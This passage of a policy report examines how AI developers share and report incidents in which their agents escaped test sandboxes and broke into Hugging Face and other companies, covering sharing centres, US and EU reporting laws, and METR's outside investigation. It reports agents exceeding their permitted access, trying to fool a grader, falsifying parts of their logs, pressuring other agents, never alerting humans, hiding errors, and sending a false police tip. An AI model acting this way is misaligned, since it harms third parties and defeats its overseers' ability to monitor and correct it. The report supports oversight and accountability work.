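By August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Visa, Intel and BlackRock. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon were contributing software, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Enterprise AI World's *NVIDIA, Along with Other Top Companies, is Introducing the Open Secure AI* lists Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as a founding member, and The Stack adds the French developer Mistral. These accounts do not mention Meta. Joining the alliance does not commit a developer to report to SAFE, and no developer could agree to do so while SAFE was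 a draft.

The Stack reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out of the alliance because he was concerned that people could turn open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) into weapons. That objection had little to do with incident reports. But the alliance promotes open models as a defence, so a company that wants to report its incidents has to join a group that has taken a side in that debate.

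The Linux Foundation is probably not the obstacle. In June, before any of the break-ins became public, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all joined Akrites, a shared team for fixing flaws in open source software that the Linux Foundation (2026) also set up. This shows that the three competitors can work together under the foundation, although fixing other people's software is less embarrassing than explaining how a company's own agents escaped. Separating SAFE from the alliance would remove Anthropic's stated objection and show whether the company had others.

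*OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also has an alternative, a public disclosure framework it announced six weeks after the SAFE draft. A public report reaches more people, but OpenAI decides what goes into it.

### What cybersecurity's sharing centres suggest

Companies have shared warnings about hackers for much longer. In the United States, industries began setting up information sharing and analysis centres in the late 1990s, with government encouragement. A bank that notices a new kind of attack can send technical traces of it to the banks' centre, which passes them on to other banks, often without naming the victim. In 2015 Congress gave companies that share such traces some protection from lawsuits and antitrust claims.

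SAFE has no safe harbour of this kind, so a confidential report to it could still end up in court if a plaintiff demanded it. Axios reports that the alliance is relying on cybersecurity's habit of sharing to persuade companies to take part anyway, and Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback". That is mildly encouraging, but the companies with the most to disclose had not joined. AI developers also have more to fear from reporting than banks do, because a bank that reports an attack is usually its victim, while a developer that reports an escaped agent is admitting that it may have harmed someone else.

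Companies can also join a sharing scheme without contributing to it. The US Department of Homeland Security opened a free automated feed of attack traces in 2016. Four years later, its inspector general found that the quality of the information had improved little, partly because few participants sent in any of their own. Sending a warning takes more work than receiving one, because it requires staff time and a lawyer's approval, so many companies will free ride by only receiving them. Some of the participants that sent nothing to the department's feed, though, probably had nothing to send.

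Free riding should be easier to control in the Forum, where six companies can see who never contributes, than in SAFE, which has over 120 members. In either group, a company that reports no failures may not have looked for any, so the others could ask each member to report how many test records it searched as well as what it found.

### Private warnings or public reports?

Sharing failures privately should let developers be more candid. A developer can show trusted engineers the faulty settings, the agent's logs and the bad advice someone gave, which its lawyers would not want published. It can also describe how an agent exploited a software flaw that the maker has not yet fixed.

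Sharing failures privately saves less time than it seems to. OpenAI's first public announcement gave little detail, and Anthropic started its review two days later. The private route from Anthropic through Irregular to OpenAI also took two days. Both were quick because the first message was brief, and a company can write a brief public message as easily as a private one.

The main drawback of private sharing is that it leaves people out. Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Security and Moonshot were all involved in the 2026 incidents, but none is a member of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but the companies that run the tests may need the warnings sooner. SAFE's draft does better because it invites testers, cloud companies and independent researchers to join.

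Outside researchers have a related problem when they find a flaw that affects several developers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that telling one developer doesn't inform the others any sooner, and that the researcher who found the flaw has to notify each of them. Adding more private channels could make this worse if the channels don't exchange reports.

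Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, proposes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the reports stay confidential but the lessons be published, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The company whose system failed could correct errors and point out dangers, but could not decide alone whether to publish. Accascina also warns that developers outside a closed network will keep making mistakes that its members already understand. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

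Leaving rivals out of a private channel reduces the good a report does, as the example of Alder, the hypothetical developer with the faulty gateway, shows. Publishing a report cost Alder 10 and saved each of its five rivals 4, for a total gain of 10. Suppose a private report costs Alder only 3, because customers and plaintiffs don't see it, but reaches only two of the rivals. The total gain falls to 5. The public report does twice as much good, but Alder is much more likely to make the private one, since a single useful report in return would cover its cost. If Alder would publish less than half the time but always share privately, the private channel does more good overall.

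Developers can share some details of a failure publicly and others privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary three-level scheme for the results of biological safety tests, in which some information goes to the public, some goes only to trusted experts, and some stays inside the company. The same approach would work for escaped agents. Alder could tell everyone to check whether their test networks can reach the internet, give the exact setting only to testers and the gateway's maker, and keep its customers' data to itself.

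METR's May 2026 report on agent incidents already worked roughly like this. Developers gave METR non-public information, and METR published what others could learn from it. OpenAI was one of those developers, but its on-call staff still advised in June that its hacking test could continue.

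## What must be reported by law, and would the law have covered the 2026 incidents?

American AI laws probably did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to report any of their 2026 break-ins. Three states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but only California's was in force that summer, and an official at the office that receives the reports said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold. The EU's AI Act may have required a report, depending partly on whether it covers a model its developer is still testing. Lawyers disagree about that, and the European Commission had not settled it by early December.

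### The four laws

California's SB 53 came first, and its duties began on 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), five days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

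The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both take their most important definition, that of "critical safety incident", from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). All three laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones can be fined for not reporting.

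Article 55 of the EU's AI Act separately requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for these reports. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still report serious incidents, but the Code's deadlines don't apply to it.

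| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
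| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
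| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Under the Code, also the harm, chain of events, causes and response |
| Made public | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary by 2029 | No duty to publish reports |
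| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU places separate duties on high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days that Sidhu and colleagues give come from Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, so the amendment makes little difference to how the law applies to the escaped agents.

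The American forms collect very little information and have no questions about what caused the incident, which safeguard failed or what the company has changed since. Alder, the hypothetical developer, could fill one in without mentioning its faulty gateway. Signatories to the Code should report much more, including an analysis of the root cause and any related near misses they know of.

None of the American laws provides for sending reports to other developers. California may pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government. Illinois has a similar list, and New York may share reports with other government bodies. New York's office has the power to consider further rules on publication and sharing after an incident, and could use that power to get details to the companies that need them.

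### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
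4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the break-in against this list in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They ruled out the first three categories because each requires a kind of actual harm that did not occur.

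The third category doesn't cover the break-in because nobody was physically hurt, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents for several days. The second category doesn't cover it either. The break-in involved a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists as ways a catastrophe could happen, but the harm fell far short of the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

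That leaves the fourth category, which does not require anyone to be hurt. An incident must meet all three of its conditions.

The first is deception. Arnold and Llerena see a case for it because the agents got around their restrictions and then tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But they also note that deception is hard to define if it depends on what an AI agent intends. The agents may have just used every means available, and in July no public information showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

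The falsified transcripts that METR later found strengthen the case that the agents used deception. OpenAI says it saw no tampering reach its monitors' logs, but the statute covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" monitoring, which arguably includes failed attempts. A stronger argument for OpenAI is that the agents escaped the sandbox, the most important control, by exploiting a software flaw rather than by deceiving anyone. A court would have to decide whether falsifying a few records during a break-in meets the statute's condition.

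The second condition concerns the setting. The agents were taking a test, ExploitGym. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that it gives an agent a known software flaw and asks it to write working attack code. The test measures hacking skill and did not call for deceiving OpenAI or attacking a real company, so Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met. OpenAI could argue that switching off a model's safeguards and asking it to break into things invites it to get around controls. But this would stretch "designed to elicit this behavior" a long way, since it would excuse almost anything an agent hacked during almost any hacking test.

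The third condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. The break-in caused limited financial loss, which Arnold and Llerena consider far from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They also point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do. If every such improvement met the condition, the condition would exclude very little.

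There is still a reasonable argument that the incident met it. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, worked together in large numbers and gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they could have changed the company's private source code. Many organisations download models from Hugging Face, so agents with a more destructive goal might have done far more damage. But the statute doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If someone already believed in June that agents could do this, the July incident would not have shown them any increase.

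Two passages elsewhere in SB 53 favour a broad reading. Courts are to construe the act "liberally" to carry out its purposes, and the legislature found that reporting lets the government respond if dangerous new capabilities emerge in frontier models. The break-in looks like a warning of such capabilities. But a court might hesitate to fine a company for misjudging wording this vague.

The first condition is arguable, the second is probably met and the third probably is not. State officials reached the same result. According to Pho (2026), in the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, so the office judged the case without much of the evidence. Its view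 is also not final, since only the attorney general can sue over a missing report.

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the test is circular. Officials often need detailed information to judge whether a model deceived its developer or became more dangerous, but reports are supposed to provide that information. Under the current law, the developer alone makes the first judgement. If it wrongly decides not to report, it risks a penalty of at most $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million mark. That may be enough to make companies report clear cases, because filing a confidential form is a small burden, but in doubtful cases their lawyers can defend a decision not to report.

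### What a report would have added

If the break-in had qualified, California would probably have learned of it after the public did. OpenAI discovered on 19 July that its agents were responsible, so its report to California would have been due on 3 August, almost two weeks after its public announcement. New York's deadline, had it applied, would have been about 22 July, a day after the announcement.

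Reports of the earlier warnings would have been more useful. If a law had required OpenAI to report the forbidden internet access that staff noticed around 26 May, the report would have been due by about 10 June under California's 15-day deadline, or about 29 May under New York's 72-hour deadline. Both dates are before the alert of 27 June and well before the break-in. But the law would have had to cover a much wider range of events, since in May nobody had been harmed and the agents had not yet entered Hugging Face. The state would also have had to pass the warning on to other developers.

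SB 53 gives the state other ways to learn about such problems. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks. If a company failed to carry out monitoring it had promised in its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if no incident was reportable. These duties may be more useful than the incident form, though neither would warn other developers directly.

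### Anthropic's incidents and some others

Nobody is known to have been physically hurt in any of Anthropic's incidents, so whether the law would have covered them also depends on the fourth category. The table applies that category's three conditions to several of the 2026 cases.

| Event | Did the model deceive its developer? | Was it outside a test designed to elicit this? | Did it show materially greater catastrophic risk? |
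|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Arguable | Probably | Doubtful |
| Claude models break into companies during Irregular's tests | Little sign of it | Probably | Doubtful |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip | No, it misled the police | Yes | No |
| An agent invents people to pressure a software maintainer in UK AISI's test | No, it misled the maintainer | Probably | Doubtful |
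| OpenAI's models hide errors, as disclosed in September | Probably | Depends on the case | Probably not |

Anthropic's break-ins fit the law less well than OpenAI's because there is little sign that Claude was trying to mislead Anthropic. Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that the real internet was fake, which was a dangerous mistake, but it did so openly in reasoning that Anthropic could read afterwards. Politico reported that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases all fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

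Because the fourth category requires deception, it excludes an agent that attacks strangers' computers but keeps an honest record of every step, however skilled the attack. Yet an agent that hides a coding error from its developer meets at least the first condition. The drafters probably had in mind a model that conceals its abilities until it is too late to stop it, which is a serious concern. But the agents of 2026 caused trouble mostly by pursuing their tasks too hard, which an agent can do without deceiving anyone.

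### Has anyone filed a report?

No incident report under any of these laws has become public, though companies may have filed some. California has an official channel for confidential reports, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the state's public records law doesn't cover what companies submit through it. New York and Illinois also exempt incident reports from disclosure.

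Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the law is being enforced. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The first official evidence should come from the yearly summary that California's Office of Emergency Services must start producing from 1 January 2027. It will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which developer was involved. If it received only one report in a year, the safest summary would include little more than the number of reports.

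The other states will take longer to publish summaries. Their reporting duties begin in January 2027, but New York's first summary is not due until 2028, and Illinois's may come as late as January 2029. If Alder reported a faulty gateway to Illinois in the law's first week, Birch might wait nearly two years for an anonymous mention of it.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Like most of California's definition, it depends on harm that has already happened.

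The first two categories don't fit the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm to their health, and even if the platform counted as critical infrastructure, Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised parts. The break-in might count as serious harm to property, depending on how a regulator valued the stolen credentials and repair work. The fundamental-rights category might apply if the agents took Europeans' personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. One of Anthropic's break-ins raises the same question, because Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's database.

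The Code of Practice fits these cases better than the Act does. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights, so OpenAI's first report would have been due on about 24 July. But a developer could argue that a voluntary code can set deadlines for reporting serious incidents but cannot widen the Act's definition of one. If the Commission accepted that argument, a break-in that exposed no personal data and did little lasting damage might not need reporting.

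### The research exemption

Even if a break-in qualifies as a serious incident, the AI Act may not apply to the test in which it happened. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the company places it on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers consider such testing outside the Act's scope.

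The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. The duty to address development risks would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans made a related argument to Bloomberg, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

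At least one of the models involved may already have been released. OpenAI named two models and described only the more capable one as "pre-release". The other was GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for work before release would not cover it, even if the exemption covered the pre-release model working alongside it.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for an agent that accidentally escapes a sandbox, even though the agent does end up in the real world. The phrase fits the false police tip better, because Anthropic deliberately sent Claude Haiku 4.5 to live web pages. The tip may therefore be among the easiest of these incidents to bring within the Act, but it was also the mildest, and because it went straight to a spam folder it would hardly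 count as serious.

The Commission has a stronger case on risk assessment than on incident reporting. Article 55 explicitly mentions development in relation to risk assessment, but a case on incident reporting would have to overcome both the exemption and a definition based on harm. The Commission could therefore penalise a company for poor containment without establishing that the company should have reported the escape.

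### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission's questions so far suggest that it is focusing on containment and testing. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

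On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or in January. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies. The Commission had not announced a formal investigation by 6 December and could still decide not to open one.

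The companies may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but nearly all the known break-ins happened before the AI Office could enforce them. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything the companies failed to fix afterwards, or over a misleading answer to one of its requests, which is also punishable under the Act.

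The Commission's power to ask questions may prove more useful to other developers than the duty to report. California's form requires only a short description, whereas the AI Office can ask why nobody was watching the test, though it has no duty to tell other developers the answer. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act allows the EU to share confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements, so American officials might learn details from the EU that no American law required OpenAI to provide.

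### Proposals for new laws

The clearest US federal response to the break-ins, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not have covered them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would also have to report events involving at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown order, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or a loss of control.

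The last two triggers are broader than California's because they don't require physical harm or proof of greater catastrophic risk. A loss-of-control trigger might well have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Lieu and Moran's bill would therefore not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, although they cited it as an example of the danger. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the exclusion was probably not a response to it.

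Some exclusion of this kind is sensible because developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour. If they had to report every instance they provoked, they would either file a very large number of reports or run fewer tests. SB 53 is more careful and excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question. The bill could adopt that wording, or end the exclusion once an agent reaches a system outside the test.

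A new federal law is more likely than it was in the summer. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. A federal law could also replace state reporting, because California, New York and Illinois all allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal standard at least as strict as their own. Illinois also requires that standard to include independent audits. Congress could instead override the state laws with a weaker federal law.

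California may act first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, called it a mistake to leave events like the OpenAI hack uncovered. SB 1047 would have covered serious failures of a developer's controls even when no deception was involved. But it, too, required the incident to increase the risk of a disaster, so it might have left the hardest part of the argument unresolved.

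OpenAI once fought SB 53 but now wants California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web. On 18 November the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53 also requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it applies to, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

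## What can outside investigators add to a company's own report?

Outside investigators can check a company's explanation of an incident against its records, and sometimes they find a better explanation. In July and August 2026, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI and worked out why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They could not ask why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue, because the terms of the investigation excluded that question. No American body investigates AI incidents the way accident investigators examine a plane crash, so outsiders mostly see what a company agrees to show them.

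### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after it announced the break-in. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and then invited them back twice. It set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. According to METR, OpenAI explained that agents first gained administrator rights over an internal server on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

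The terms listed seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They also excluded judging OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

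OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although it agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the investigators' private report had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators corrected errors and changed some of the emphasis and tone. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report notes.

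The investigators' right to describe the terms of their access proved valuable. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To test whether these were enough, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. They described this limitation in their draft. OpenAI then ran a larger check, found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to study a much fuller set. If OpenAI could have forbidden any mention of the missing data, it would have had less reason to supply it.

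In the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, a similar test traced 93 of 100 messages to their exact origin and six more to their likely authors. METR discovered only at this stage that agents had falsified small parts of some of their records, so investigators should check agents' logs against other evidence before relying on them.

The outside investigators could not use the prototype that ran about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they couldn't rerun the test with one thing changed to see what caused its behavior.

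The three investigators had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. Using another developer's model would have been safer but could have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a rival. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers might avoid both problems, if it were good enough.

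### Two accounts of one break-in

OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on the same day, 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI had drawn partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published.

The reports differ most on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test solutions. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it, which is closer to the account in OpenAI's shorter summary. The agents had been able to produce the answer to any task since the first hours of their message board. A developer that read only the technical report might respond by hiding its answers better,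 which would not have stopped these agents.

The reports also differ on how many tasks are impossible. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model solved make up 22% of the test. METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. Both figures could be right if models solved some of the impossible tasks in unintended ways. In that case, a developer that removed only the tasks no model had solved would leave some impossible ones in the test.

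METR also describes how the agents organised themselves. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but help the group. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. Other developers could test whether an agent that sees others misbehaving tells anyone.

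OpenAI's report covers much that METR's terms excluded. It gives examples of training tasks that rewarded cheating, and it describes the damage, including four private code repositories that agents downloaded from Hugging Face. It also discloses that on 19 July a different unreleased model, in a separate test, found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's server. OpenAI had repeated part of its own failure within days, but METR could not investigate this because its period ended on 13 July.

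| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Mostly 7–13 July | April to July |
| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | To learn how the grader worked | To find solutions |
| How agents cooperated | Detailed, with examples of their reasoning | Brief |
| How training contributed | Excluded | Examples, and rates over one training run |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | Mostly excluded | Described |
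| Missed warnings and repairs | Excluded | Described, with little on who decided what |
| Gaps in the evidence | Measured and explained | Little |

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions given to the agents. According to METR, the agents were told to use one specified software flaw and that they would fail if they used any other approach. That makes it hard to blame the incident on vague instructions.

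Forlini also found Hugging Face's account, published in July, more technical than OpenAI's. A victim with good logs can check a developer's account without the developer's permission. METR, for example, used Hugging Face's account to confirm when the attack had ended.

### Were the terms too narrow?

On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. These claims came from a New York Times article of 3 September, but METR had already published most of these facts in its own report. Nearly all the data did come from one week, although the formal period was 18 days. The letter doesn't mention that OpenAI expanded the available data during the inquiry.

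The letter also mentions nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had found since the audit and suggests that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Fortune reports that one group, the Nightingale Collective, found agent activity from before and after the period its first report covered. Researchers think this activity came from a separate group of agents, which had permission to use the web. METR's terms did not let it ask whether the Hugging Face agents had used their board to attack anyone else. Outsiders without access could look for other affected websites but couldn't see OpenAI's internal records.

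The investigators had defended the arrangement in their report, before the letter, calling it "an excellent precedent" and saying it was very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while OpenAI was still investigating. In July METR had proposed a much deeper inquiry, which The Decoder described in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see what had caused the behaviour. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

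The investigators also acknowledged that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They said this influenced how they handled drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. When OpenAI published its own findings, it called the inquiry independent, and it does not seem to have answered the complaints about its terms.

If independence requires investigators to control the questions and the published text, this inquiry was not fully independent. It was still much more useful than OpenAI's account alone, because it corrected the stated motive and identified which parts of the evidence were missing.

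### Anthropic's agreement

In September Anthropic announced broader terms. METR would investigate all four break-ins by Claude models during Irregular's tests, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, and the two organizations could extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

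These terms would let METR ask whether the break-ins were part of a pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. How much other developers gain depends on whether METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, since wide access would otherwise mainly help Anthropic.

The inquiry was useful even before METR had the records, because Anthropic discovered the January break-in while gathering transcripts for it. An outside inquiry forces a company to assemble its evidence for investigators who won't rely on its account of what is missing.

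Anthropic also published the full transcript of Claude Mythos 5's attack, so anyone can check the company's interpretation. This takes little effort, and other developers could do the same. It works best when there is only one agent's run to publish. OpenAI, by contrast, would have had to remove credentials and other companies' data from more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long.

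### Four developers at once

In the spring, METR had tried another kind of inquiry for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), studying how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the two agreed on what could be made public. The companies saw a draft of the final report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

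METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to stop. METR published this on 19 May. OpenAI's agents had begun leaving one another notes a week earlier, and OpenAI's staff noticed about a week later.

The report's 44 incidents include sandbox escapes, faked results and attempted cover-ups, according to The Decoder. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-generated summary, counts about 25 that involved deception, including five that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. For the report as a whole, METR drew on its own tests, information from the companies, published documents and an exercise that probed Anthropic's defences from the inside. Its summary does not give the number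 of incidents from each source, so readers can infer little from the total about how often agents misbehave.

A single company's report can't show whether an agent failure comes from that company's training or from something its rivals also do. METR found such failures across the major developers, which makes a common cause more likely. A developer that had found none in its own records therefore had good reason to check them again.

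METR accepted limits on its reporting in exchange for the companies' cooperation. The companies could make information about themselves anonymous, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. Readers therefore can't always tell which developer had which problem, or whether one developer's failure came after a similar one at a rival. Any company could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, so a fifth developer could have taken part and left because it disliked the findings. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

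### What an investigator needs

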